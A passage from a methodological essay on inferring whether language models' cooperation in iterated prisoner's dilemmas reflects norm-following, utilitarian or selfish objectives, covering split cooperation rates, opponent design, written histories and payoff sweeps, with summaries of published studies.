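The test works only if the model knows which round is last. It should also compare rounds that follow the same move by the opponent. Otherwise, the model with rates of 0.9 and 0.3 would drop from 0.78 to 0.42 in the last round without any change in its policy if its opponents had cooperated 80% of the time just before the earlier rounds and 20% of the time just before the last one. Playing the same game without announcing its length is a useful control, because a drop caused by looking ahead should then disappear.

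A missing drop is weaker evidence than a drop. Defecting in the last round against Tit-for-Tat gains only 1 point, and a model may not have learned to do it. It could not have learned to if its training never showed the number of rounds left. A more sophisticated strategic player may also show no drop, because it defects in every round. If it expects the opponent to defect in round 10 whatever happens, it has no reason to cooperate in round 9, and the same argument then applies to each earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

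The lack of a future round may also lead a language model to cooperate rather than defect. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (2024), GPT-4 played a one-time prisoner's dilemma framed as an interaction between friends. Its output gave the lack of a later chance to repair the friendship as a reason to cooperate. High cooperation in a last round could come from similar reasoning, and would then depend on the story in the prompt. If cooperation instead drops in the last round, the model may simply be reproducing training text that says players defect then.

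### Which parts of the past to split by

Splitting cooperation by the opponent's last move is enough to measure how often a model breaks the norm, which refers only to that move, but it is not enough to identify the model's policy. For example, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift cooperates after CC and DD and defects after CD and DC, where the model's own move is written first. Against an opponent who tosses a coin, these four states are equally common, so Win-Stay-Lose-Shift cooperates 50% of the time after either move by the opponent. A model that tosses a coin has the same rates. Splitting by the model's own move as well distinguishes the two policies, because the cooperation rates after CC, CD, DC and DD are 100%, 0%, 0% and 100% for Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and 50% throughout for the coin-tossing model.

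The problem is the same as with the pooled rate. Any conditional rate is itself an average over whatever the split leaves out. Grim requires a longer memory still, because a Grim player who has seen a defection ten rounds ago treats a cooperative partner differently from one who has not. (The four-state version of Grim manages this by using its own last move as a reminder, which works only if it never defects or cooperates by mistake.)

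Splitting by more variables leaves fewer rounds in the same log for estimating each cooperation rate. Splitting by the opponent's previous move gives two rates, splitting by both players' previous moves gives four, and also splitting by ten possible numbers of remaining rounds gives 40. It is more practical to split only by variables that would affect cooperation differently under the competing objectives. Here, those are both players' moves in the previous round and whether the current round is the final one.

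This choice can miss models that react to something else. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes a player that decides by its past rewards and ignores what its partner did. It is meant for games where a player cannot see its partner's moves. "Consequentialist" here means that the player judges its partner by results, not that it aims for the largest total.

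The player keeps track of its average reward so far and cooperates as long as that average is above a threshold:

$$T = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}$$

Here $\rho_{CC}$ is the player's average reward when both sides cooperate, $\rho_{CD}$ is its average reward when it cooperates and the partner defects, and $\alpha$ sets how lenient the player is. In the game of giving, these averages are 3 and 0, so $\alpha$ = 1/3 gives a threshold of 2.

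Suppose the opponent cooperates for ten rounds and then starts to defect. The player's average falls from 3 but takes five defections to reach 2, so the player cooperates after each of the first four and retaliates only after the fifth.

In another game, the opponent defects for five rounds and cooperates from then on. The player opens with cooperation, earns nothing and defects from round 2. Its average payoff does not rise above 2 until the end of round 9, so it defects three times against an opponent who has just cooperated. Splitting its cooperation by the opponent's last move makes the player look forgiving in one game and exploitative in the other. An observer might attribute the difference to random trembles, although the player followed its rule exactly in both games.

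Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run guarantees for the rule under certain conditions on the game. If the partner always cooperates, both players get the average reward of mutual cooperation. If the partner's behaviour keeps the player's long-run average below the threshold, the partner earns no more than it would from mutual defection. In more complex games, the two policies that the player switches between are trained separately, one on the sum of both payoffs and one on only the player's own, so calling the player utilitarian or selfish would describe only one of them.

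In the game of giving, an observer cannot tell whether a model reacts to the payoff or the moves of the last round, because each payoff corresponds to one pair of moves. A payoff of 4, for example, always means DC. This one-to-one match no longer holds over longer stretches, as above, or when the same act can lead to different payoffs.

Peysakhovich and Lerer created the second situation with two versions of the video game Pong. In the standard version, a player who scores gains 1 point and the partner loses 2. In the risky version, the partner has a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is the same. They compared their player with one that judges each of its partner's acts by the consequences expected at the time of the act.

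The safety measure is a player's score against a selfish partner, minus what a selfish player would score against that partner. In the standard version, it was −4.6 for the player that reacts to rewards and −5.2 for the one that judges acts. In the risky version, with games of 1,000 time steps, the scores were −12.2 and −3.1, respectively. The player that reacts to rewards noticed exploitation only when a rare loss occurred. A tester could use the same design on a trained model by keeping the opponent's acts fixed, varying the luck, and checking whether the model's cooperation changes.

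### What language models do after cooperation and after defection

An early GPT-4 result shows how much the longer history can matter. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds, with the length announced, against an opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. Each player got 8 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and a lone cooperator 0. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the opponent's single defection.

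Over the nine remaining rounds, GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting and would have earned 72 by cooperating. Defecting also lowered the two players' total from 16 to 10 points per round and broke the norm in every round from 3 to 10, so GPT-4's play fits neither the utilitarian nor the norm-following objective. Grim would play this way, and so would a strategic player who has realised that the opponent does not retaliate. GPT-4's cooperation rate in these rounds is 0% after either move, the same as for Always Defect, so telling Grim from Always Defect would require a partner who has never defected.

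Akata and colleagues also changed what they told GPT-4 about the opponent. When they told it that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earns the most points. When they added one sentence saying that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3. In the journal version, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), they varied the order and names of the options and the unit of payment. Joint cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two combinations, so the unforgiving play was not an accident of wording.

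In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) used a test called MoralSim to put nine language models in a wider range of situations. The models played a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a pool that they then share equally. Three of the four framings added a moral issue: a contract between business partners, users' privacy, or an environmentally safe product. One fixed opponent always cooperated and another always defected, so after the opening round, splitting the results by opponent also splits them by the opponent's last move.

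Under the moral framings, the pooled cooperation rate ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were fairly close, at 56% and 68%, and nearly all of the gap between them came from how they treated defectors. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 79% of the time with the cooperator and 32% with the defector, compared with 75% and 62% for GPT-4o.

The contract framing is the easiest to interpret because the choice affects only the two partners, who have agreed to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. The table gives the cooperation rates in the version without a risk of bankruptcy.

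| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, partner cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma, partner defects | Public goods, partner cooperates | Public goods, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 10% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 2% | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 17% |

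In the public goods version, the pool only redistributes money between the partners. A utilitarian therefore has no reason to pay in, and a selfish player facing a constant defector has a reason not to. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini still reported all their earnings to a partner who reported none. This is good evidence that they were following a norm, but that norm was to honour the contract, which is stricter than a norm against defecting on a cooperator.

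Yet in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same contract, GPT-4o and o3-mini almost always defected on a defecting partner. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the prisoner's dilemma may make defection seem legitimate by listing it as an explicit option. Whatever the reason, conditional rates from one game did not carry over to the other. DeepSeek-R1 changed just as much. It went from defecting on everyone to something close to Tit-for-Tat. (The reported scores fit games of 12 rounds, in which Tit-for-Tat would score 8% against a constant defector for its opening move alone.)

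Other details of the prompt had similar effects. In the prisoner's dilemma about privacy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated with the cooperator in every round. When the prompt added that the model's company would go bankrupt if profits fell too low in any month, its cooperation rate fell to 2%. Even a correctly split rate can average over runs that followed different policies. In the same game without the bankruptcy rule, GPT-4o cooperated with the cooperator 40% of the time, but the spread across its five runs is so wide that two must have been fully cooperative and three fully uncooperative.

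*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the largest set of split rates, covering 25 models in ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts showed the full history, labelled the moves with neutral letters and announced the number of rounds. All the models played against fixed strategies, and 16 also played against each other. The table shows eight of the 25.

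| Model | Pooled cooperation rate | After opponent's cooperation | After opponent's defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
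| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Ministral 14B have almost the same pooled cooperation rate, but Ministral cooperated after a defection nearly five times as often as Haiku did. GPT-5.3 and LLaMA 3.3 70B also have close pooled rates, but GPT-5.3 cooperated more after the opponent cooperated, while LLaMA cooperated more after the opponent defected, which is a mild version of the reversed Tit-for-Tat.

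Affonso emphasises the 48-fold difference between the pooled cooperation rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano. Part of this difference arises because the opponent had just cooperated in 72% of Opus's rounds but in only 31% of GPT-5 Nano's. If Opus had kept its conditional rates but the opponent had just cooperated in only 31% of its rounds, its pooled rate would have been about 32%. The two policies are still very different, but the rates after cooperation, 92.8% for Opus and 2.1% for GPT-5 Nano, describe the difference better than the pooled rates do.

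Affonso's results for each round also allow a version of the last-round test. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% in round 9 to zero in round 10, as a strategic objective predicts, and GPT-4.1's fell from 47% to 1.5%. Affonso did not split these figures by the opponent's last move, but Gemini's rate of zero holds whatever the opponent did in round 9, so a change in the opponents' behaviour cannot explain its drop.

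Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56% of games in round 9 and 57% in round 10, whereas people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round, according to Affonso. Opus started at 100%, but its rate could have fallen without any change in policy. A model with the same conditional cooperation rates would reach 57% if 59% of its opponents had cooperated in the round before. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may not apply backward induction to these choices.

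Opus's high rate after cooperation, low rate after defection and lack of a drop in the last round fit the norm-following row of the prediction table. A utilitarian would have cooperated after defections as well, at least in the game of giving. But cooperating does not always raise the players' total in this study's games. In one of the four prisoner's dilemmas, a lone defector gets 7 points and mutual cooperators get 3 each, so cooperating with a cooperator lowers the total from 7 to 6. In another, mutual defectors get 2 each and a lone defector gets 4, so cooperating with a defector leaves the total at 4. The utilitarian prediction therefore changes from game to game, so rates pooled over all ten games cannot test it.

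Affonso also labels the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and compares them to Grim, because they cooperated after less than 3% of defections. But Tit-for-Tat would never cooperate right after a defection either. Grim differs in that it keeps defecting after the opponent has returned to cooperation, and a rate measured right after a defection cannot show this. The rates after cooperation are also inconclusive, because one in nine of the moves they count falls in round 10. A model that always reciprocates until then and defects at the end would score about 89% at most. Gemini 3 Pro's 77.5% could therefore combine a last-round defection with either some grudges or trembles. Distinguishing these would require rates split by the model's own previous move and by earlier defections, which the study does not report.

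## Choosing opponents and histories so that every state occurs

A tester can measure a conditional cooperation rate only in states that come up in play, and those depend largely on the opponent. If a model cooperates with probability 0.98 in every state, Tit-for-Tat, which copies the model's previous move, defects in only about 2% of rounds. In 100 episodes of ten rounds, the model makes 900 choices after the opening moves, and only about 16 of them follow a defection by Tit-for-Tat, compared with about 450 if the opponent chose each move by coin toss.

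For each standard opponent, the four middle columns of the table give the share of this model's choices that would follow each outcome in a long game. Outcomes are written with the model's move first. The last column gives the share that would follow a defection by the opponent in ten-round episodes.

| Opponent | CC | CD | DC | DD | After a defection, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 98% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
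| Always Defect | 0% | 98% | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 96% | 2% | 2% | 0.04% | 2% |
| Grim | 0% | 98% | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 49% | 49% | 1% | 1% | 7% |
| Random | 49% | 49% | 1% | 1% | 50% |

Short and long games against Grim or Win-Stay-Lose-Shift produce very different states. Both strategies start defecting after the model first defects, which happens after 50 rounds on average. Grim then defects for the rest of the game, while Win-Stay-Lose-Shift defects until the model happens to defect again.

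None of these opponents makes DC or DD common, because both states require the model to defect. Against Tit-for-Tat, DD would occur about once in 300 ten-round episodes. The rarity of DC is a serious problem, because the model's response to it distinguishes Tit-for-Tat from Grim and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift.

If a model's rates differ between states, the tester can guess those rates and calculate the frequencies in advance. Malik sets out the calculation as a table of 16 transition probabilities, one for each pair of current and next outcomes. If every outcome can eventually lead to every other, the frequencies settle at the same values regardless of the opening moves.

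### Opponents that defect at random

A random opponent is easy to build and defects often. But a strategic player should always defect against it, so a model that rarely cooperates with a random opponent might still reciprocate against Tit-for-Tat.

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, play 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five opponents. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt showed the previous ten rounds and gave a 70% chance of another round, but did not name the opponent's strategy. Against the random opponent, the model's average probability of defecting rose from 0.75 in the first ten rounds to 0.93 in the last ten. It identified the opponent as random in only about a quarter of rounds, so it seems to have defected because it was unsure rather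 than because it had worked out the best response.

A compromise is an opponent who copies the model's last move but does the opposite with some probability $e$. It cooperates with probability $1-e$ after the model cooperates and $e$ after it defects. By the condition in the previous section, a strategic player in the game of giving should then cooperate if

$$\gamma\,(1-2e) > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The next table applies this to the model that cooperates 98% of the time.

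| Chance of reversing the copied move | Choices that follow a defection | Cooperation pays if γ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 12% | 0.42 |
| 20% | 21% | 0.56 |
| 30% | 31% | 0.83 |
| 50% (Random) | 50% | never |

A reversal rate of 10% or 20% yields six to ten times as many defections as plain Tit-for-Tat and still gives a patient strategic player a reason to cooperate.

### Opponents that follow a script

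A scripted opponent defects in preset rounds, for example rounds 4 and 7 of ten, and cooperates in the others. Every model then faces defections in the same two rounds, and two of its nine choices after round 1, those in rounds 5 and 8, come immediately after a defection.

The drawback is that the model may work out that the opponent isn't responding to it. DeepSeek's play against Always Cooperate, the simplest script, shows how quickly this can happen. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a multiple-choice question to test which of the five types the model took its opponent to be. By the end of its reasoning, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.65 in rounds 1–10 and 0.98 in rounds 11–20. Its probability of defecting rose from 0.60 to 0.92. In one game, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the remaining 23.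 The average cooperation rate for that game would combine two different ways of playing.

Short games leave less time for this. The tester can also pick at random which rounds are preset in each episode and have the opponent play Tit-for-Tat in the rest, so that the model's moves still have consequences.

When a scripted opponent switches strategies, the rounds played against it need to be split further by the time since the switch. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports that language models took an average of 3.7 rounds to adapt when an opponent changed strategy mid-game. The figure is rough, and the paper is inconsistent about whether people adapt faster. But if adapting takes several rounds, a model will respond differently to the first defection after a switch than to the fifth.

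### Histories written into the prompt

A tester can also write the earlier rounds into the prompt and ask for a single move. This can produce any state, including DC and DD, as often as needed. If a model never defects on its own, this is also the simplest way to find out what it does after several unpunished defections.

Many studies already give language models the history as a summary in each new prompt. If the model keeps none of its earlier reasoning, a summary of rounds it actually played is identical to an invented summary with the same moves. But invented moves may be implausible. For a model that cooperates 98% of the time, three defections in a row have a probability of 8 in a million. Training on its own games will hardly have shaped the model's response to such a record, and that response may have little bearing on how it normally plays.

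The tester can limit this problem by changing as little as possible. To produce CD, the tester can take a game the model really played, stop after a round of mutual cooperation and change the opponent's last move to a defection. Only DC and DD may require changing one of the model's own moves. The tester should also compare the rates from written histories with those from real games in the states that occur in both. If the rates differ there, the written histories are a poor guide to the rare states.

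The model may also detect that the history was invented. This is more likely when the history is presented as a conversation, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments, because the invented moves then appear as the model's own earlier messages. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when somebody has inserted or edited such messages. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models recognise their own text and react to it. A summary of moves contains no sentences in the model's own style, so it probably gives fewer clues.

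### Why the rates change with the opponent

A model can show different conditional rates against different opponents without changing its policy. Tit-for-Two-Tats, for example, defects only if the opponent defected in both of the last two rounds. It cooperates after every defection by an opponent that never defects twice in a row, after 50% of a random opponent's defections, and after almost none of Always Defect's in a long game.

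The difference remains when we also split by the model's own last move. After CD, Tit-for-Two-Tats cooperates every time if the opponent's defections are isolated, but only two thirds of the time against a random opponent. The rate depends on what usually came before the CD round, which depends on the opponent.

A model that responds only to the last round should have the same four rates against every opponent. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the model is using something else, such as earlier rounds, the round number or an estimate of the opponent's type.

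Games against a single opponent may not show how many past rounds a model's policy uses. Malik describes an argument by William Press and Freeman Dyson about what a player gains by remembering more than its opponent. If the opponent remembers only the last round, any player with a longer memory can be replaced by one with a one-round memory without changing the average outcomes. The replacement's cooperation rate in each state is the original player's rate averaged over the older histories that tend to precede that state. A one-round policy may therefore fit data from one such opponent well, even if the model's real policy uses many rounds. But the average changes with the opponent, so a policy fitted to games against Tit-for-Tat can fail to predict the model's moves against Random.

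DeepSeek's games against Tit-for-Tat suggest that the model used older rounds to judge its opponent. Cooperating was the best response, since the 70% chance of another round is just above the two-thirds threshold for these payoffs. Yet the model's probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten. As mutual defections built up in the record, the model increasingly took Tit-for-Tat for Always Defect. In one game it had settled on Tit-for-Tat as the answer, then came across one of its own old defections in the record and talked itself out of it. (The ten visible rounds may not have been enough to tell the two apart, because both defect every time against a model that keeps defecting.)

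### Testing whether older rounds matter

The direct test is to keep the last round fixed and change the earlier ones. There are four possible histories for one round, 16 for two and 64 for three, so it makes sense to choose pairs that differ in one informative way. The two histories below differ in whether the opponent copies the model.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
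| Model's moves in both histories | C | D | C | D | C | C |
| Opponent who copies | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| Opponent who does not copy | C | D | C | D | C | C |

Both histories end in CC. In each, the opponent cooperates four times, and each player earns 14 points in the game of giving. A model that responds only to the last round, or only to its average payoff, should therefore respond the same way to both. But the second opponent cooperated after both of the model's defections and after only one of the three cooperative moves it had a chance to answer. A patient strategic player should cooperate after the first history and defect after the second if more rounds will follow. A norm-follower and a utilitarian should cooperate after both. Six rounds may be too few for a model to notice the pattern, so a tester who finds no difference should try longer versions.

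Several studies have varied how much history language models can see. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds, with between 0 and 80 previous rounds visible. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time with one visible round, 92% with two, 36% with five and 21% with 80. The extra rounds changed how often it cooperated, so it was using more than the last round.

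Five of the other six models cooperated in almost every round of the prisoner's dilemma whenever they could see at least one previous round. Their records showed mutual cooperation in nearly every round, so a longer record gave them little new to react to, and their steady cooperation doesn't show that they ignored the older rounds.

A longer prompt could change a model's behaviour regardless of its content. Liu and colleagues tested this in a trust game, in which one player can give another money in the hope of getting more back. They kept 80 rounds visible but replaced all except the last two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested, and the more real rounds they left in, the smaller the increase. The content of older rounds therefore mattered, at least in that game. The experiment changed the moves as well as their origin, so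 it can't show whether models treat invented and real records of the same moves differently. The results are also pooled cooperation rates, in which a small change in one player's response can grow as the other player reacts to it.

The effect of a longer record varies between models. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2 kept defecting when it could see only the last ten rounds, but returned to full cooperation after about round 50 when it could see all previous rounds. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played the same way with either record. Longer memory generally supports cooperation in theoretical models of evolving populations, according to *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025). Longer memory therefore does not necessarily cause a decline like the one in GPT-OSS-20B.

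The order of past events can matter too. In *When Machines Meet Each Other* (Yu Liu, Wenwen Li and colleagues, 2025), 50 players based on GPT-5 predicted how many of them would join an activity that becomes more valuable as more take part. Longer histories brought the predictions closer together when past outcomes had moved steadily in one direction, but not when they had gone up and down.

### Matched histories and shuffled labels

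Models that faced different opponents are hard to compare if their conditional rates depend on earlier rounds. In Affonso's study, Claude Opus 4.6 reciprocated cooperation more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, but some of the gap may come from their opponents. Opus played only fixed strategies, once each per game, while Haiku also played 16 language models, including itself.

A better design gives every model the same set of written histories, with equal numbers ending in CC, CD, DC and DD. How many each state needs depends on the size of the difference the tester wants to detect. The histories should have the same length and the same number of rounds remaining in all four groups, because otherwise timing could cause a difference between states. The tester can then run real games against the same opponents to measure how often each model reaches those states by itself.

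The wording around the histories should also stay fixed. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) notes that studies have no standard way of presenting past rounds, so their results are hard to compare. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that rewording the same history usually changed cooperation by less than 10 percentage points. Changing the layout of the model's role description had a far larger effect. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 points lower with a bulleted description than with a plain paragraph of the same meaning. The largest such gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2, so a check on one model is weak evidence about another.

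The model should also reason before every answer or before none. In one of Liu and colleagues' games, with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round when it gave only its decision and in 7% of rounds when it reasoned first.

Finally, the tester should give the actions neutral labels and shuffle which label means cooperation. Suppose a model picks the first option 90% of the time whatever has happened. If the first option always means cooperation, the model cooperates 90% of the time in every state and looks like a utilitarian. If it means cooperation in only half the episodes, the overall rate falls to 50%, and the model looks as if it is tossing a coin. The tester can see that the model is responding to the position of the option only by separating the results for the two arrangements, which are 90% and 10%. This check is especially important for a model trained with one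 fixed set of labels. Affonso drew one of six pairs of letters for each game and shuffled the order of the options in every round.

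## Changing the payoffs to separate efficiency from private incentive

A model that cooperates in every state may be following the norm or maximising the total score. A tester cannot find out which by choosing better opponents or histories, because every cooperative move in the game of giving raises the total by 2 points. Each cooperative move also lowers the model's own score by 1 point. To learn which of these numbers the model responds to, the tester has to change one and hold the other fixed. Moving the model to another well-known game, as Tennant and colleagues did with four others, usually changes both.

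### Three sweeps

The transfer sweep moves $t$ points from the lone defector to the lone cooperator, leaving the defector with $4-t$ and the cooperator with $t$. The total payoffs stay at 6 for two cooperators, 4 for one and 2 for none. Against a cooperator, the model gets 3 by cooperating and $4-t$ by defecting. Against a defector, it gets $t$ by cooperating and 1 by defecting. In both cases, cooperating instead of defecting changes its own payoff by $t-1$, a loss when $t < 1$ and a gain when $t > 1$.

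The efficiency sweep varies the benefit $b$ that cooperating gives the other player from 0.5 to 4. Two cooperators get $b$ each, two defectors get 1 each, a lone defector gets $1+b$ and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating always loses the model 1 point, but it changes the players' combined payoff by $b-1$, so it raises the total only if $b$ is above 1.

| Game | Each, if both cooperate | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Each, if both defect | Effect of cooperating on own payoff | Effect on total |
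|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0, same as *b* = 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +2 |
| *t* = 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | +2 |
| *t* = 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| *t* = 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 | +2 |
| *t* = 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | +1 | +2 |
| *b* = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| *b* = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| *b* = 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| *b* = 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +3 |

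The first row belongs to both sweeps, so the model's cooperation rate there should be the same in each. Games with $t$ of 1 or more, or $b$ of 1 or less, are not prisoner's dilemmas, but that doesn't matter for this purpose.

The third sweep multiplies every payoff by the same positive number. This changes the size of the model's loss and of the gain to the total, but not their signs or their ratio. The model's choices should therefore stay the same, which makes this sweep a control for the other two.

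All three sweeps need an opponent whose moves don't depend on the model's, such as one that tosses a coin or follows a fixed script. Against Tit-for-Tat, a selfish model would cooperate whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $1/b$. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, it would switch from defecting to cooperating at $b$ = 1.11, which a tester could hardly distinguish from a utilitarian's switch at $b$ = 1. In the transfer sweep, cooperating with Tit-for-Tat lowers the model's payoff by $1-t$ now and raises it by $3-t$ in the next round, so any selfish model with $\gamma$ above one third would cooperate throughout, as a utilitarian would.

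The tester also has to make clear that the opponent will not react to the model's moves. The prompt can state that the opponent chose all its moves before the game began, or the tester can ask for a single move in an announced last round.

### Predicted responses

With such an opponent, looking ahead makes no difference, and the strategic and myopic selfish objectives lead to the same choices.

| Objective | Transfer sweep | Efficiency sweep | Rescaling |
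|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-following, after the opponent's cooperation | Cooperate at every *t* | Cooperate at every *b* | No change |
| Norm-following, after the opponent's defection | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Utilitarian | Cooperate at every *t* | Defect below *b* = 1, cooperate above | No change |
| Selfish, strategic or myopic | Defect below *t* = 1, cooperate above | Defect at every *b* | No change |

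A model may also care about the other player's points, but less than about its own. Let $w$ be the weight it gives them, from 0 for a selfish player to 1 for a utilitarian. Cooperating costs the model $1-t$ and gives the opponent $3-t$ in the transfer sweep, and costs 1 and gives $b$ in the efficiency sweep. The model should therefore cooperate if

$$t > \frac{1-3w}{1-w} \quad\text{(transfer)} \qquad\qquad b > \frac{1}{w} \quad\text{(efficiency)}$$

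If a model values the opponent's points half as much as its own, it switches at $b$ = 2 in the efficiency sweep and cooperates throughout the transfer sweep. If it values them a fifth as much, it switches at $t$ = 0.5 in the transfer sweep and defects throughout the efficiency sweep, because it would switch only at $b$ = 5, which is outside the range. Each sweep can measure some weights that the other can't. When a model switches in both sweeps, the two estimates of $w$ should agree.

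The rates still need to be split by the opponent's last move. One of the mixed rewards in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* adds the norm penalty of 3 to the model's own payoff. If the opponent had just cooperated, a model that had learned this objective would cooperate at every $t$, but if the opponent had just defected, it would switch at $t$ = 1 like a selfish player.

The same mixed objective is an exception to the rule that rescaling the payoffs does not change the model's choice. In the original game, defecting gains the model 1 point, which is less than the penalty of 3. If the tester multiplies the payoffs by 4 and leaves the penalty at 3, the gain becomes 4 points and defecting is the better choice. Rescaling can change the choice unless every term in the model's objective scales with the payoffs or none of them depends on the payoffs.

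Noise in a model's choices is another exception. If a model chooses the better action more reliably when more points are at stake, its cooperation rate in a given state moves away from 50% as the payoffs grow but stays on the same side of 50%.

The transfer sweep also narrows the gap between the two players' payoffs in the unequal outcomes, from 4 points at $t$ = 0 to zero at $t$ = 2. A model whose objective penalizes inequality as well as losing points would switch below $t$ = 1 if told that the opponent would cooperate, because defecting would create a gap. If told that the opponent would defect, it would switch above $t$ = 1, because cooperating would create one. Announcing the opponent's next move in some of the games is enough to test for this.

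### When cooperating wastes points

When $b$ is above 1, a norm-follower and a utilitarian both cooperate after the opponent has cooperated. At $b$ = 0.5, cooperating takes 1 point from the model and gives the opponent only half a point, so the utilitarian should defect, while the norm still requires cooperation if the opponent has just cooperated. Across the three sweeps, these two objectives lead to different moves only in the cells with $b$ below 1. The transfer sweep cannot separate them because cooperating always raises the total there.

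The trouble is that "cooperate" may no longer mean the same thing in these cells. A model could have learned the norm in at least three forms:

- The norm may apply to a name. If "action1" meant cooperation throughout training, the model may keep choosing "action1" after the opponent does, whatever it pays.
- The norm may apply to gifts, meaning acts that cost the giver something and help the other player. Giving up 1 point so that the opponent gets half a point is wasteful but still a gift, so the model would cooperate.
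- The norm may apply to whatever leaves both players better off if both do it. At $b$ = 0.5, two defectors get 1 point each and two cooperators get half a point each, so defecting has become the cooperative choice. A model with this norm would defect, as the utilitarian does.

Cooperation at $b$ = 0.5 is therefore good evidence against a utilitarian objective, but defection there is poor evidence against a norm.

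Adding a cell with $b$ = 0 helps separate the first two forms. The model then gets 0 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the opponent does, so it has no benefit to reciprocate. Its choice also has no effect on the opponent's payoff. A model that still cooperates is following the name of the action or has misread the payoffs. Shuffling the action names between episodes distinguishes these two explanations.

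### Reading a sweep

Suppose a model plays the efficiency sweep against a coin-tosser, with shuffled action names. It plays enough games that chance probably explains only differences of a few points. The rates below are invented. The pooled rate is the average of the other two, because a coin-tosser cooperates and defects equally often.

| Benefit *b* | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
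| Cooperation after the opponent's cooperation | 92% | 94% | 93% | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| Cooperation after the opponent's defection | 6% | 10% | 57% | 79% | 84% | 86% |
| Pooled cooperation rate | 49% | 52% | 75% | 87% | 89% | 91% |

The model is not selfish, since it usually cooperates even though cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 point in every column. The pooled rate rises steeply around $b$ = 1, and a tester who saw only that row might conclude that the model is a rather noisy utilitarian.

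The split rates, however, are best explained by a model that follows a norm of returning cooperation and aims for the larger total where that norm leaves the choice open. After the opponent cooperates, the model hardly responds to $b$, even where cooperating lowers the total. Concern for the opponent's payoff could explain the 92% cooperation rate at $b$ = 0.5 only if the model valued the opponent's points at more than twice its own, so the norm is a much simpler explanation. After the opponent defects, the norm leaves the choice open, and the rate jumps by 47 percentage points between $b$ = 0.75 and $b$ = 1.25, as it would for a player who wants the larger total.

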